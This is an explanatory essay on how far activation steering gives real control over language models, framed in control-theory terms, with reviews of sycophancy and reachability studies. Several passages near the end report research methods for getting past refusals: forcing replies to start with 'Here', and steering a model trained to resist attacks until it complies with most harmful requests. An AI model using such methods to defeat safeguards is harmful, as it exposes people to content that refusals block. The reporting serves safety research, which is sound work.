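# How much control activation steering gives over a model's behavior

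## Activation steering and the questions control theory asks of it

Activation steering changes how a neural network behaves by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. It leaves the weights learned in training unchanged. Steering usually shifts the activations along a single direction. Researchers have used such shifts to make language models more truthful, less toxic, more or less likely to refuse requests, and less likely to flatter. The method is appealing partly because it takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a direction in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

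Control theory is the mathematics engineers use to work out what they can and can't make a system such as an aircraft or a furnace do, and how to do it. Papers on steering use its terms freely, but engineers use "control" in a fairly demanding sense. If steering lowers the rate of flattery on a test set, it has changed behavior under conditions close to those of the test. That result doesn't show whether the steering would still work from a different prompt, at twice the strength or after forty messages. Control theory has definitions that make each of these questions precise.

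### Where the push goes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and most steering work relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score for every possible next token, uses the scores to pick one, appends it to the text and starts again.

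The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers pass information to later layers by adding to the stream, so a vector added from outside carries forward just as a layer's own output does, until some later layer cancels it. Attention, the part of each layer that copies information between positions, can also carry the change to later tokens.

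### The difference-in-means recipe

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering direction from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued other text. A vector made from "weddings" minus a blank space, added at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, raised the share of continuations about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

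One pair is a noisy basis for a direction. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over many, and their treatment of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts, shows the procedure well. They took multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic answer and one that was not. They wrote out each question twice, with identical text except for the last letter, which picked the sycophantic answer in one copy and the other answer in the second. They ran both copies and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the position of that letter. Write a⁺ for the sycophantic copy's activation and a⁻ for the other's. The steering direction over N pairs is then

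v = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

This equals the mean of one group minus the mean of the other, hence the name "difference in means". Both sides of each pair contain the same question text, so most of what is unrelated to agreeing should cancel.

To steer, one adds the direction to the residual stream h at the chosen layer while the model answers something new:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, with positive values pushing toward the behavior and negative values away from it. Panickssery and colleagues applied the rule at every token position after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B steered at layer 13 with α = 2 called it a great idea. With α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

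The recipe has changed little since. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) still uses it for sycophancy, with 100 pairs, but first scales v to length one, which makes strengths hard to compare between papers. If v is the raw difference, α = 1 means a push as large as the average gap between the two groups. If v has length one, α is a distance in activation space, and a distance of 6 may have little effect on one model and ruin the output of another. The paper also pushes at three neighboring layers instead of one, so the total push can differ even between two papers that both use unit vectors.

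With a unit vector the immediate effect is exact: the projection v·h, which measures how far the activation already lies along the direction, rises by α whatever the prompt. The effect on behavior has no such guarantee, because the remaining layers are nonlinear. Let y(h) be some measured behavior, such as the probability of agreeing. For small α, calculus gives

y(h + αv) ≈ y(h) + α · (∇y(h)·v)

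where ∇y(h) is the gradient, the list of rates at which y responds to each coordinate of h. The response is proportional to α near the starting point, but the slope depends on h, and therefore on the prompt. It can be steep for one prompt, flat for the next and negative for a third. For large α the approximation fails altogether. A local nudge is an effect established only where this approximation, or something like it, happens to hold.

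### State, input and output in a language model

A system's state is the information needed at a given moment to predict how it will respond to later inputs. For an ordinary language model, the text so far is enough, since the model can recompute everything else from it. Under steering, the text may not be enough. Models usually store the activations of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and steering applied fifty tokens ago has altered some of those stored activations. Two runs with identical transcripts can then respond differently to the same next message.

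The input is what the controller chooses, here the push αv, though a prompt is also an input. The output is what someone measures, such as a toxicity score or how often the model endorses a false claim. A disturbance is an influence the controller does not choose, such as a new user message, a retrieved document or random sampling.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies two more definitions from control theory to generative models. The reachable set of a starting state, such as a particular opening prompt, is every output that some allowed sequence of inputs can produce from that state by a given time. Controllability is a stronger property. A system is controllable on a set of targets if it can reach all of them from every starting state under consideration. Suppose steering can bring a model's agreement with false claims down to 5% when the topic is politics, but never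 below 30% when it is medicine. The 5% target is then in the reachable set of the political prompts, but the model is not controllable to 5% over both topics.

A system is observable if measurements of its outputs over time are enough to work out its state. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, describes unobservable states as those that cannot be determined from the outputs, whatever inputs one applies. Researchers can record every activation in a language model, so the difficulty is extracting the quantity that matters. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. But being able to read a quantity does not mean being able to change it. In the case of steering, *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that a variable can be easy to decode from the activations and yet have no causal connection to the model's output.

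The remaining distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop control. Ordinary steering is open-loop because someone picks α beforehand and applies the same push whether or not the model was about to flatter the user. A closed-loop controller measures the activation first and adjusts the push to match. For example, it might hold the projection v·h at a target value, the setpoint β\*, by setting α = β\* − v·h each time. The push is then large when the projection is far from the target and zero when it is already there. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, build a more elaborate controller around the same error term, β\* − v·h.

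### Four clocks

All these terms depend on a notion of time, which can be defined in several ways for a language model. The table lists four that a controller could use.

| One time step is | State | Input the controller can choose | What feedback can measure | Typical disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of a forward pass | Activations at the current token | Push added at that layer | Activations at that layer | Error in the controller's model of the layers |
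| One generated token | Text so far and stored activations | Strength for the next token | Activations, or the text so far | Random sampling |
| One conversation turn | Whole transcript and stored activations | Prompt, or strength for the next reply | A score for the last reply | The user's next message |
| One agent step | Transcript and stored activations, plus the files, web pages or objects the agent acts on | Instruction, or strength for the next action | The result of the action | A failed tool, or someone else's changes |

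A controller's time steps can be layers, tokens or agent steps, and "closed-loop" means something different for each. An agent step may take hundreds of tokens, and each token takes a pass through dozens of layers. Skifstad and colleagues treat layers as time steps. Their controller compares the projection with its setpoint at every layer and corrects the error as the forward pass proceeds. They run it again for each new token, but its plan covers only one forward pass and doesn't account for tokens feeding back into the model.

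When a time step is one token, every language model already runs in a kind of loop, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. This loop by itself has no target and corrects no error. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), an early formal treatment of whether prompts can bring a model to any chosen state, contrasts it with a loop closed over meanings, in which whole sentences are judged against an outside standard. Rules that steer only when a projection crosses a threshold do use feedback, usually with one token as the time step. For Cheng and colleagues, a time step is a turn of dialogue, and feedback comes in through the user's next message.

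So a controller that is closed-loop over 32 layers can still be open-loop over a 40-message conversation. Suppose the direction v tracks sycophancy well in the first reply but poorly by the twentieth. The layer-by-layer controller will keep hitting its setpoint, but the sycophancy will drift because nothing in the loop measures it.

### Why one direction can be enough, or not

A steering direction is only one of thousands, but it can move a model off a single line. A system with two state variables is enough to show why.

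Let the state be x = (x₁, x₂) and let it evolve by

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + b·u(t)

where A is a matrix describing what the system does on its own, b = (0, 1) is the only direction we can push in, and u(t) is the size of the push at step t. Take A to have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). One can think of x₁ as a position and x₂ as a speed: at each step the speed adds to the position, and we can change only the speed. Starting from (0, 0), two pushes give

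x(2) = Ab·u(0) + b·u(1) = (u(0), u(0) + u(1))

since Ab = (1, 1). The vectors b and Ab point in different directions and together span the plane, so any target is two steps away. To reach (3, 1), push by 3 and then by −2. The first push sets the speed, the system's own motion turns speed into position, and the second push tidies up the speed. A different starting state changes the numbers but not the conclusion.

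Now let A be the identity matrix, which leaves the state where it is. Then Ab = b, so every push moves x₂ and nothing moves x₁. From (0, 0) the system can reach (0, 1) or (0, 500), but no number of steps takes it to (3, 1). The input direction b is the same in both cases, so the difference in which states the system can reach comes from A.

The general test, which Dahleh and colleagues derive, is whether the vectors b, Ab, A²b, …, Aⁿ⁻¹b span the whole space, where n is the number of state variables. If n steps are not enough to reach a state, more steps will not help. A system can fail this test even if its dynamics mix the variables. Lall, in *Controllability and state transfer*, gives the example of a system that swaps its two variables at every step while the input pushes both equally. Swapping equal values changes nothing, so if both variables start at zero, they always stay equal.

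Two features of the small example carry over to steering. First, the two pushes had to differ. If we apply the same push u at both steps, as people normally do with a steering direction, the state after two steps is (u, 2u), so the reachable set at that moment is a line again. Second, we can reach a state without being able to stay there. At (3, 1) the speed is still 1, so the position moves to 4 at the next step whatever push we apply.

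The size of the pushes also matters. If we weaken the coupling so that the first row of A is (1, 0.01), the plane is still reachable in principle, but getting to (3, 1) in two steps now takes pushes of 300 and −299. Lall measures this by the minimum energy, the smallest sum of squared pushes that reaches the target. The spanning test allows pushes of any size, but a language model's text becomes incoherent when the push is too large.

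The number of layers also limits control. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If its layers were linear, adding one vector of adjustable strength at each layer could move the final activation in at most 32 independent directions in a single pass. That may be enough to reduce flattery, which doesn't require control over all 4,096 dimensions. Whether it is enough depends on the model's dynamics and can't be determined from the steering direction alone.

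### What would count as control

Cheng and colleagues argue that work on controlled generation tends to assume, without checking, that the desired output is reachable, that it is reachable from any starting state, and that the output depends directly on the control setting, which they call calibration. *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from Lund's engineering faculty (LTH), lists further requirements for a controller, which should reduce the effect of disturbances, avoid injecting too much measurement noise, and stay insensitive to variations in the system. For a language model, it is reasonable to expect steering to reach its target from varied starting states, in proportion to the request, despite disturbances, over time, and with small side effects. A method that meets fewer of these requirements gives less control and is closer to a local nudge.

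Results on sycophancy show that steering can easily pass one test and fail another. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) applied the additive rule to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on topics where the unsteered model agreed with the user whichever of two opposite opinions the user held. At α = 2, agreement on those topics fell from about 93% to 9%, which would meet a target of "below 10%".

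The starting state made a large difference, though. On the ethics of zoos, the model looked sycophantic by the same measure, with agreement at 73% and 87% for the two opposing views. The pattern across other topics predicted an effect of 72%, but Buchan measured 24%.

Evidence conflicts on whether the effect of steering is proportional to its strength. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tested difference-in-means steering on nine combinations of model and dataset. They computed a rank correlation between strength and effect, which is +1 when every increase in strength increases the effect. The average was −0.12. On Google's Gemma 2, honesty rose at moderate strength, collapsed at higher strength and then partly recovered. By contrast, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*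 (2026) reports stable, monotonic shifts on five Llama and Qwen models. Chen and colleagues were comparing difference-in-means steering with their own method and tested it up to very high strengths, so their average probably understates how consistently it works at moderate strengths. Even a perfect rank correlation would not establish proportionality, because it shows only that the effect increases with strength, not by how much.

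Sharma and colleagues test steering against a disturbance. They give models stored memories of a user's past statements, some of them mistaken, which pull the answers toward what the user already believes. With a filter on the memories, steering at a strength of −1.5 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's sycophancy from 35.8% to 31.3%, a difference that could be due to chance on 149 items. Without the filter, the same steering raised sycophancy on factual questions by 8.2 points, as scored by one of the three models that graded the answers.

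These experiments provide little evidence about how steering's effects change over time. Buchan scored whether a reply agreed or disagreed, mostly from its opening sentences, and Sharma and colleagues graded single replies of at most 512 tokens.

Side effects are easy to miss when an evaluation measures only the target behavior. Buchan also tested statements the model should agree with, and found that steering cut agreement by 20% on well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that the moon landing was real. A test on false statements alone would not have shown this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

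Large steering strengths can damage the text, which also limits the behaviors steering can reach. In Buchan's experiment, fewer than 68% of replies were valid at α = 4. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B broke down at a strength of 6 and Llama 3.1 8B at 20. If a target needs a stronger push than the model can take without breaking down, it is outside the reachable set for that direction, even if weaker pushes work well.

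## Which outputs and internal states can be reached

Steering can miss a target because the strength was badly chosen or because no strength along that direction would reach it. The reachable set distinguishes these cases because it includes every outcome the allowed inputs can produce, not only the outcomes of inputs someone tried. Researchers first defined reachable sets for language models in work on prompts. Their definitions also apply to steering, but their numerical results do not.

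### Reaching an output with a prompt

Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some opening text leads the model to produce that sentence with probability close to one in a finite number of steps. A sentence is meaningful if a person could have assembled it from pieces of text on the Internet, which leaves out gibberish. The definition requires near certainty because a model that picks its tokens at random gives every possible string some chance of appearing, so every string would otherwise count as reachable.

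Soatto and colleagues then asked when a user who takes turns writing with a model can make the last few tokens of the conversation read as desired. The user writes some of those tokens directly, so the difficulty is controlling the ones the model writes. Control is possible only if, for any recent tokens and any desired next token, some choice of earlier text makes the model produce that token. A much stronger condition would be enough to guarantee control, namely that the user can select every possible next token by changing a single token of the context. They concluded that chatbots are controllable over meanings. Because an exhaustive search over inputs is impossible in practice, that conclusion rests on a postulate about the behavior of well-trained models.

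In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences and measured how often some short prompt, placed before a fixed piece of text, could make a chosen token the model's top-scoring next token. They call a model k–ε controllable on a set of texts and targets if, in at most a fraction ε of cases, no prompt of k tokens or fewer reaches the target.

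*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* tested Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B on Wikipedia passages, using search algorithms to find prompts of up to ten tokens. Across 5,000 passages, these prompts made the models predict the actual next token more than 97% of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens a model already considered most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, the success rate on Falcon 7B fell to 46%. Even so, prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the tokens that could be reached, a token's original rank had little bearing on how long a prompt it needed.

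All these figures are lower bounds, because a better search might have succeeded more often. They also concern a single output token, which is much narrower than a behavior such as flattery.

Showing that an output is out of reach takes a different kind of argument, and Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average, with one part coming from the fixed text and the other from the k prompt tokens. Suppose the fixed text's part has a component at right angles to the desired output. The prompt's part must cancel it, but k tokens can contribute at most k·γ, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the length of the longest token vector. The target is therefore unreachable whenever

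‖y⊥‖ > k·γ

where y⊥ is the component that needs canceling. The limit exists because token vectors have bounded length. Steering doesn't face it in this form, since whoever steers chooses how long the added vector is, up to the point where the text breaks down.

### Estimating a reachable set by sampling

Cheng and colleagues wanted a method that works for any model and any kind of input, without looking inside the model. Written out, the reachable set of a starting state x₀ after t steps is

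R(x₀, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ produce output y at step t }

Nobody can try every input, so the GenCtrl toolkit draws inputs at random and records the outputs. To make this workable, it sorts a continuous score, such as the formality of a text, into N bins and ignores any bin that random inputs hit with a probability below some threshold p.

The number of samples needed follows from a short calculation. If random inputs hit a bin with probability at least p, then m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep that chance below an error δ_R, it is enough to take at least N samples and

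m ≥ ln(δ_R / N) / ln(1 − p)

With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, this gives ln(0.0001) / ln(0.95) ≈ 179.6, or 180 samples for each starting state.

Controllability requires that the same outputs can be reached from every starting state. GenCtrl relaxes this by defining an α-controllable set, which contains every output that can be reached from at least a share 1 − α of starting states. (Here α is a tolerance, not the steering strength.) With four opening prompts and α = 0.25, an output is in the set if it can be reached from at least three of the prompts, and those three can differ between outputs.

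To estimate this set, GenCtrl samples k starting states, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the outputs that appear in all of them. An output that too few starting states can reach should survive k such checks with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. Let ε be the amount of wrongly included output we are willing to accept, and δ_C the chance of exceeding it. Then we need

k ≥ ln(ε · δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

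For α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, this gives 57 starting states. The confidence in the whole estimate is at least

(1 − δ_C) · (1 − δ_R)ᵏ = 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷ ≈ 0.90

The exponent k appears because all 57 reachable sets have to be right at once. If sampling misses an output for even one starting state, that output drops out of the final answer. An error of 0.05 per starting state needs only 104 samples, but over 57 starting states it leaves a guaranteed confidence of 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. The last row of the table shows the sample sizes that Cheng and colleagues used and the per-state error that the first formula gives for them.

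| Error per starting state | Samples per starting state | Starting states | Total conversations | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 57 | 5,928 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 180 | 57 | 10,260 | 0.90 |
| about 0.0003 | 204 | 61 | 12,444 | 0.95 |

Raising confidence from a useless level to 90% takes less than twice as many conversations. In a check on Google's Gemma 3 4B, the formula gave a sample size of 104 when about 40 would have been enough, so its overestimate was not extreme.

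GenCtrl's estimate tends to include too much. If an opening prompt leads to a certain bin 4% of the time, the bin is below the 5% threshold, but 180 samples will almost certainly hit it at least once, so GenCtrl will count it. GenCtrl also counts every score within a margin of a score it observed. A finding that a model is not controllable is therefore more reliable than a finding that it is controllable.

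"Reachable" also means something different here from what it meant for Bhargava and colleagues. They searched for the one prompt that works, which may almost never come up when inputs are drawn at random. GenCtrl would classify an output as unreachable if only such prompts could produce it. Lowering p lets it detect rarer outputs, but the number of samples needed rises quickly. Detecting outputs that appear once in a thousand tries, with the other settings as in the second row, would take 9,206 samples per starting state and more than half a million conversations in all.

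### Asking three models for a given formality

In their main experiment on text, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models (SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) to write a story at a given level of formality between 0 and 1. The starting states were opening lines, unrelated to the task, that another model had written. A separate neural network scored each story. If the score was off, the next user message said whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Each conversation lasted up to five turns.

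When given only the request, no model was fully controllable within five turns, and all three tended to write formally. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that the models could write text at both ends of the scale, but these requests did not reliably produce it. After they added five worked examples to the first message, the controllable sets of Qwen and Gemma covered the whole range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3's covered 57% of it.

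Full coverage requires only that some request produce each score, even if it isn't the request for that score. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how closely models followed requests, using the average gap between the requested and actual scores. For Qwen with examples, the median gap across starting states was 0.09, compared with an expected 0.33 if the model's formality were random. Gemma had the same coverage but followed requests less closely.

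The two measures can give very different results. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for pictures with a given color saturation. Two of the generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of saturations, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Both models are controllable by the formal definition, though a user would not consider them so.

Feedback helped, but the scores did not settle on the target. The models often overshot, even though each message stated the size of the error. When Qwen was asked for a formality of 25.65%, it first wrote a sentence that scored 12.27% and then corrected it to 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it began at 99.72%. In its remaining turns it swapped "at once" for "immediately" and "without delay", and the scores stayed near 99.6%. GenCtrl counts this second result as a success because the experiment allowed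 an error of 10 percentage points.

Whether examples or feedback mattered more depended on the model. Qwen and Gemma covered more of the range after one turn with examples than after five turns of feedback without them, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, coverage kept rising with size. Most of the improvement in following requests came among the smaller models, and the 14-billion-parameter model still missed by about 0.25 on average. That error is closer to random than to the 0.09 that a model less than a third its size reached with five examples, so the way the request was written mattered more than size on this task.

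Results on one task did not predict results on another. When Cheng and colleagues asked models for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma's controllable set covered 61% of the range and Qwen's covered 7%. Qwen often fell back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". SmolLM3 usually gave an odd or even number when asked for one, but was not controllable on that task. A model can have high average accuracy and still be unable to reach some output from a minority of starting states.

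All these experiments used prompts as inputs. The framework also allows activation steering, and the two formulas don't depend on the kind of input. Someone could sample steering strengths between −2 and 2 instead of formality requests and would need exactly as many samples. The guarantees would hold only for that range of strengths, that scoring method and that set of opening prompts. The formality percentages therefore don't show what steering can reach.

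One of the mathematical results covers steering directly. Steering strength can vary continuously, but a model that always takes its top-scoring token can produce at most V^τ different texts after τ tokens, where V is the size of its vocabulary. So a smooth increase in strength changes the text in jumps and leaves it unchanged in between. If the model instead samples its tokens at random, the expected score of its text can vary smoothly with strength, even though each single text cannot.

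### What one push per layer can reach

Sampling shows what a model does without explaining why. For steering, linear control theory gives at least a rough upper limit. Take one token on its way through L layers, and suppose the controller may add a fixed vector v_ℓ after each layer ℓ, multiplied by a strength u_ℓ of its choice. Let d_ℓ be the difference this makes to the activation after layer ℓ, compared with no steering. For small pushes, each layer acts on this difference approximately like a matrix A_ℓ, so

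d_ℓ = A_ℓ · d_ℓ₋₁ + u_ℓ · v_ℓ

Starting from zero and applying this layer by layer gives the difference at the end:

d_L = u_L · v_L + u_L₋₁ · A_L v_L₋₁ + … + u₁ · A_L ⋯ A₂ v₁

This is a sum of L vectors, each multiplied by a strength the controller picks, so it always stays within a space of at most L dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is 32 dimensions out of 4,096.

This calculation is first-order and holds only near the activations of one prompt, because the matrices change from prompt to prompt. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation for the last token of a prompt. It treats the shift in a measured output as a weighted sum of the pushes, with one weight, or gain, for each layer.

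Most steering uses far less than this allowance. To first order, the states reachable by steering one layer with one adjustable strength form a line. The same is true when three neighboring layers share one strength, as in Sharma and colleagues' tests.

Steering along one direction may be enough to lower flattery, but it becomes a problem when other behaviors should stay the same. If a unit push along one direction lowers flattery by 10 points and agreement with true statements by 4, no strength of that push changes flattery alone. If a unit push along a second direction lowers them by 2 and 4 points respectively, then adding one unit of the first and subtracting one unit of the second lowers flattery by 8 points and leaves agreement with true statements unchanged. To first order, setting several behaviors independently takes at least as many adjustable strengths as there are behaviors. Buchan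 found that steering against sycophancy also reduced agreement with well-established facts, which is the kind of side effect one would expect when only one strength can be adjusted.

Steering can reach states that the linear calculation rules out, partly because the model's layers are not linear. As t varies, the point (t, t²) traces a curve that no straight line contains, even though t is the only number being chosen. Similarly, 32 steering strengths acting through nonlinear layers can trace a curved surface that extends into many more than 32 dimensions. The surface itself still has at most 32 dimensions, so it misses nearly all of the 4,096-dimensional space.

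If the controller can choose new steering strengths for every token during generation, it sets 32 more numbers each time, and attention carries the effects of earlier steering forward. After 128 tokens it has chosen 4,096 numbers, so the counting argument no longer rules out any activation. Some activations may still be unreachable, because many of those choices may have nearly the same effect. Ordinary steering doesn't gain this freedom, because it keeps one strength throughout.

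A small push can also have a large effect, because changing the first word of a reply can change everything after it. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) forced models, without steering, to begin their replies to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here". On Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of requests that got past the model's refusals from 4% to 93%, as judged by matching phrases in the replies. To get the same result, steering might only have to change the first token's scores enough to make a different word score highest.

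### Making a model produce one chosen sentence

The layer count assumes that the directions are fixed and only the strengths vary. A controller that can choose the whole vector has far more freedom. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) looks back on two early experiments, from 2019 and 2022, that show how much. In both, researchers froze a model's weights, chose a target sentence, and used gradient-based optimization to find a vector that made the sentence as probable as possible when added to the model's activations.

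The first experiment used LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The researchers added the vector to that summary at every step, and with their largest model they recovered at least 99% of tokens exactly. The second experiment tested 256 passages from films, books, news and Wikipedia on the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer with a 768-dimensional residual stream. Adding a vector at one layer, only at the first position, was nearly always enough to reproduce the whole passage. At layer 6, the overlap with the target text averaged 99.8 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

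The overlap depended heavily on where the vector was added. Adding it to the token embeddings, before the first layer, reduced the overlap to 34, even though it was added at every position. Adding it after the last layer gave an overlap under 7, because the vector needs later layers to turn it into different words at different positions.

These results are consistent with the layer count because they concern a much larger set of inputs. A freely optimized vector has 768 adjustable numbers in this model and can produce almost any short text, whereas steering along a fixed direction adjusts only one number, the strength.

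This isn't enough for usable control. The optimization starts from the finished sentence, so whoever runs it must already have the text they want the model to write. It also has to run again for each new sentence. Every sentence was recovered from the same blank start, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vector would still work after a different prompt or if a user interrupted. In control theory terms, the experiment shows that an input exists for each target from one starting state, but it doesn't supply a controller, which is a rule for finding the input from a description of the target, such as "less flattering".

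The vectors can reproduce a sentence partly by storing its text. To test whether they did only this, the researchers built sequences of random tokens from their LSTM's vocabulary of 20,234. They could still recover sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. Such a sequence holds about 400 bits of information, all of which must come from the vector, because knowledge of language doesn't help a model predict random tokens. Real sentences of similar length were easier to recover, which suggests that the vectors also draw on what the model has learned.

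The 2022 work also tried a method closer to the modern one. It averaged the optimized vectors for positive restaurant reviews and for negative ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. Adding this direction to "the desserts were very bland" at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 changed nothing, but at 1.5 and 2.0 the sentence became "the desserts were very tasty". The argument about discrete text predicts this jump. After averaging, the direction can reverse the review's sentiment but no longer lets anyone choose the words.

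### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering and prompting both change what a model does, but Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost never produces exactly the same internal state as a prompt could. Steering a model into misbehaving therefore doesn't by itself show that some prompt can do it too. They treat the model as a function from prompts to activations. This function is not surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every point in its target space, because there are only countably many prompts and a continuum of possible activations.

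The paper proves three theorems. Under the first, if the model's weights and the steering vector are random, the steered activation matches no prompt's activation, with probability one. The second extends this result to difference-in-means directions, which are not random because they come from the model itself. The third covers an adversary who chooses a vector to make the steered activation equal that of some other prompt at one position. At the next position, the two activations almost surely differ.

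All three proofs use the same idea. For a steered prompt and any candidate prompt, g is the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. If the transformer's components are smooth, g is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero, which rules out the first case, so randomly drawn weights give an exact match with probability zero. Because there are countably many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero. Mishra and colleagues use an earlier theorem to extend the result to weights after a finite amount of training. The proofs do not cover models that store numbers at reduced precision.

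The theorems are correct but imply less about behavior than they may seem to. They hold for pushes of any size, so even a push of one billionth, far too small to change a single word, takes the activation to a point that no prompt produces. Steering therefore can't be effective just because it reaches points that prompts can't reach exactly. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as one likes. Prompts of limited length can't come arbitrarily close to every activation, but they might come close enough to produce the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues leave the study of near matches to future work.

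Two activations don't have to be close to produce the same text. There are infinitely many possible activations but a limited number of possible replies, so many activations must lead to the same reply. A prompt could get an unsteered model to write everything a steered model writes, with activations that stay far from the steered ones.

Mishra and colleagues ran experiments that bear on near matches, using Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered the models to stop refusing on ten harmful requests and to take on an "evil" persona on ten other prompts. They then tried to recover a prompt from the activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, and even the closest token produced activations far from the steered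 ones. When the researchers used the nearest token at each position despite the mismatch, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

This is better evidence than the theorems that steering reaches internal states that prompts don't, because it measures actual distances. But the search covered only prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply, much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The longer prompts therefore produced similar behavior through different activations, a possibility the theorems leave open.

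Testing whether steering reaches behaviors that prompts cannot requires comparing outputs. In one such comparison, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand attacks on its internal activations refused every harmful request, both when asked plainly and when forced to begin its answer with "Here". Under steering, it complied with 91% of the requests. Steering therefore reached a behavior that this one attack could not. However, forcing the first word is about the simplest attack there is, and a prompt search as thorough as the one Bhargava and colleagues ran for single tokens might have found a prompt that made the model comply.

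## What a single steering direction achieves in practice

A reachable set contains everything that some allowed push could produce. In practice, people usually steer a model with only one direction, built from a few hundred examples and added at one layer with one strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested how well this works on 50 behaviors. In the closest earlier study, Tan and colleagues (2024) had found many behaviors that steering did not change at any layer or strength, and some that it shifted in the wrong direction.

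### Fifty behaviors in one model

The behaviors included formatting habits such as double spacing, stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, imitations of Marie Curie and Alan Turing, the Big Five personality traits, and misalignment behaviors such as sycophancy and power seeking. For each behavior, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for something neutral. They paired every prompt with 20 questions and took the difference in mean activations between the two sets at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 then graded the steered replies from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed the trait, how coherent they were, and how relevant they were to the question.

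The table compares average trait scores under steering with those the same model got when a prompt simply told it whom to play.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Formatting gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing well but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

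Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions the model already has but can't supply the knowledge that a specific identity requires. Llama has that knowledge, since it scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted, but the steering direction failed to bring it out. The limit applies to what an average over a few prompts captures at one layer, not to added vectors in general, because the optimized vectors Subramani describes could make GPT-2 reproduce whole passages.

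The ranking of the categories is less certain than the table suggests. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, persona archetypes and formatting peaked highest, while personality traits and misalignment behaviors peaked lower. They don't reconcile this ranking with the one in the table, though public figures came last in both.

High trait scores also came with less relevant and less coherent replies. Averaged over all behaviors, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted replies. Many steered replies showed the trait without addressing the question. For some behaviors, this drop in quality may have raised the trait score. Hallucination scores, for example, were more than 60 points higher under steering than under prompting, but a judge can easily mistake a confused, off-topic answer for a fabricated one.

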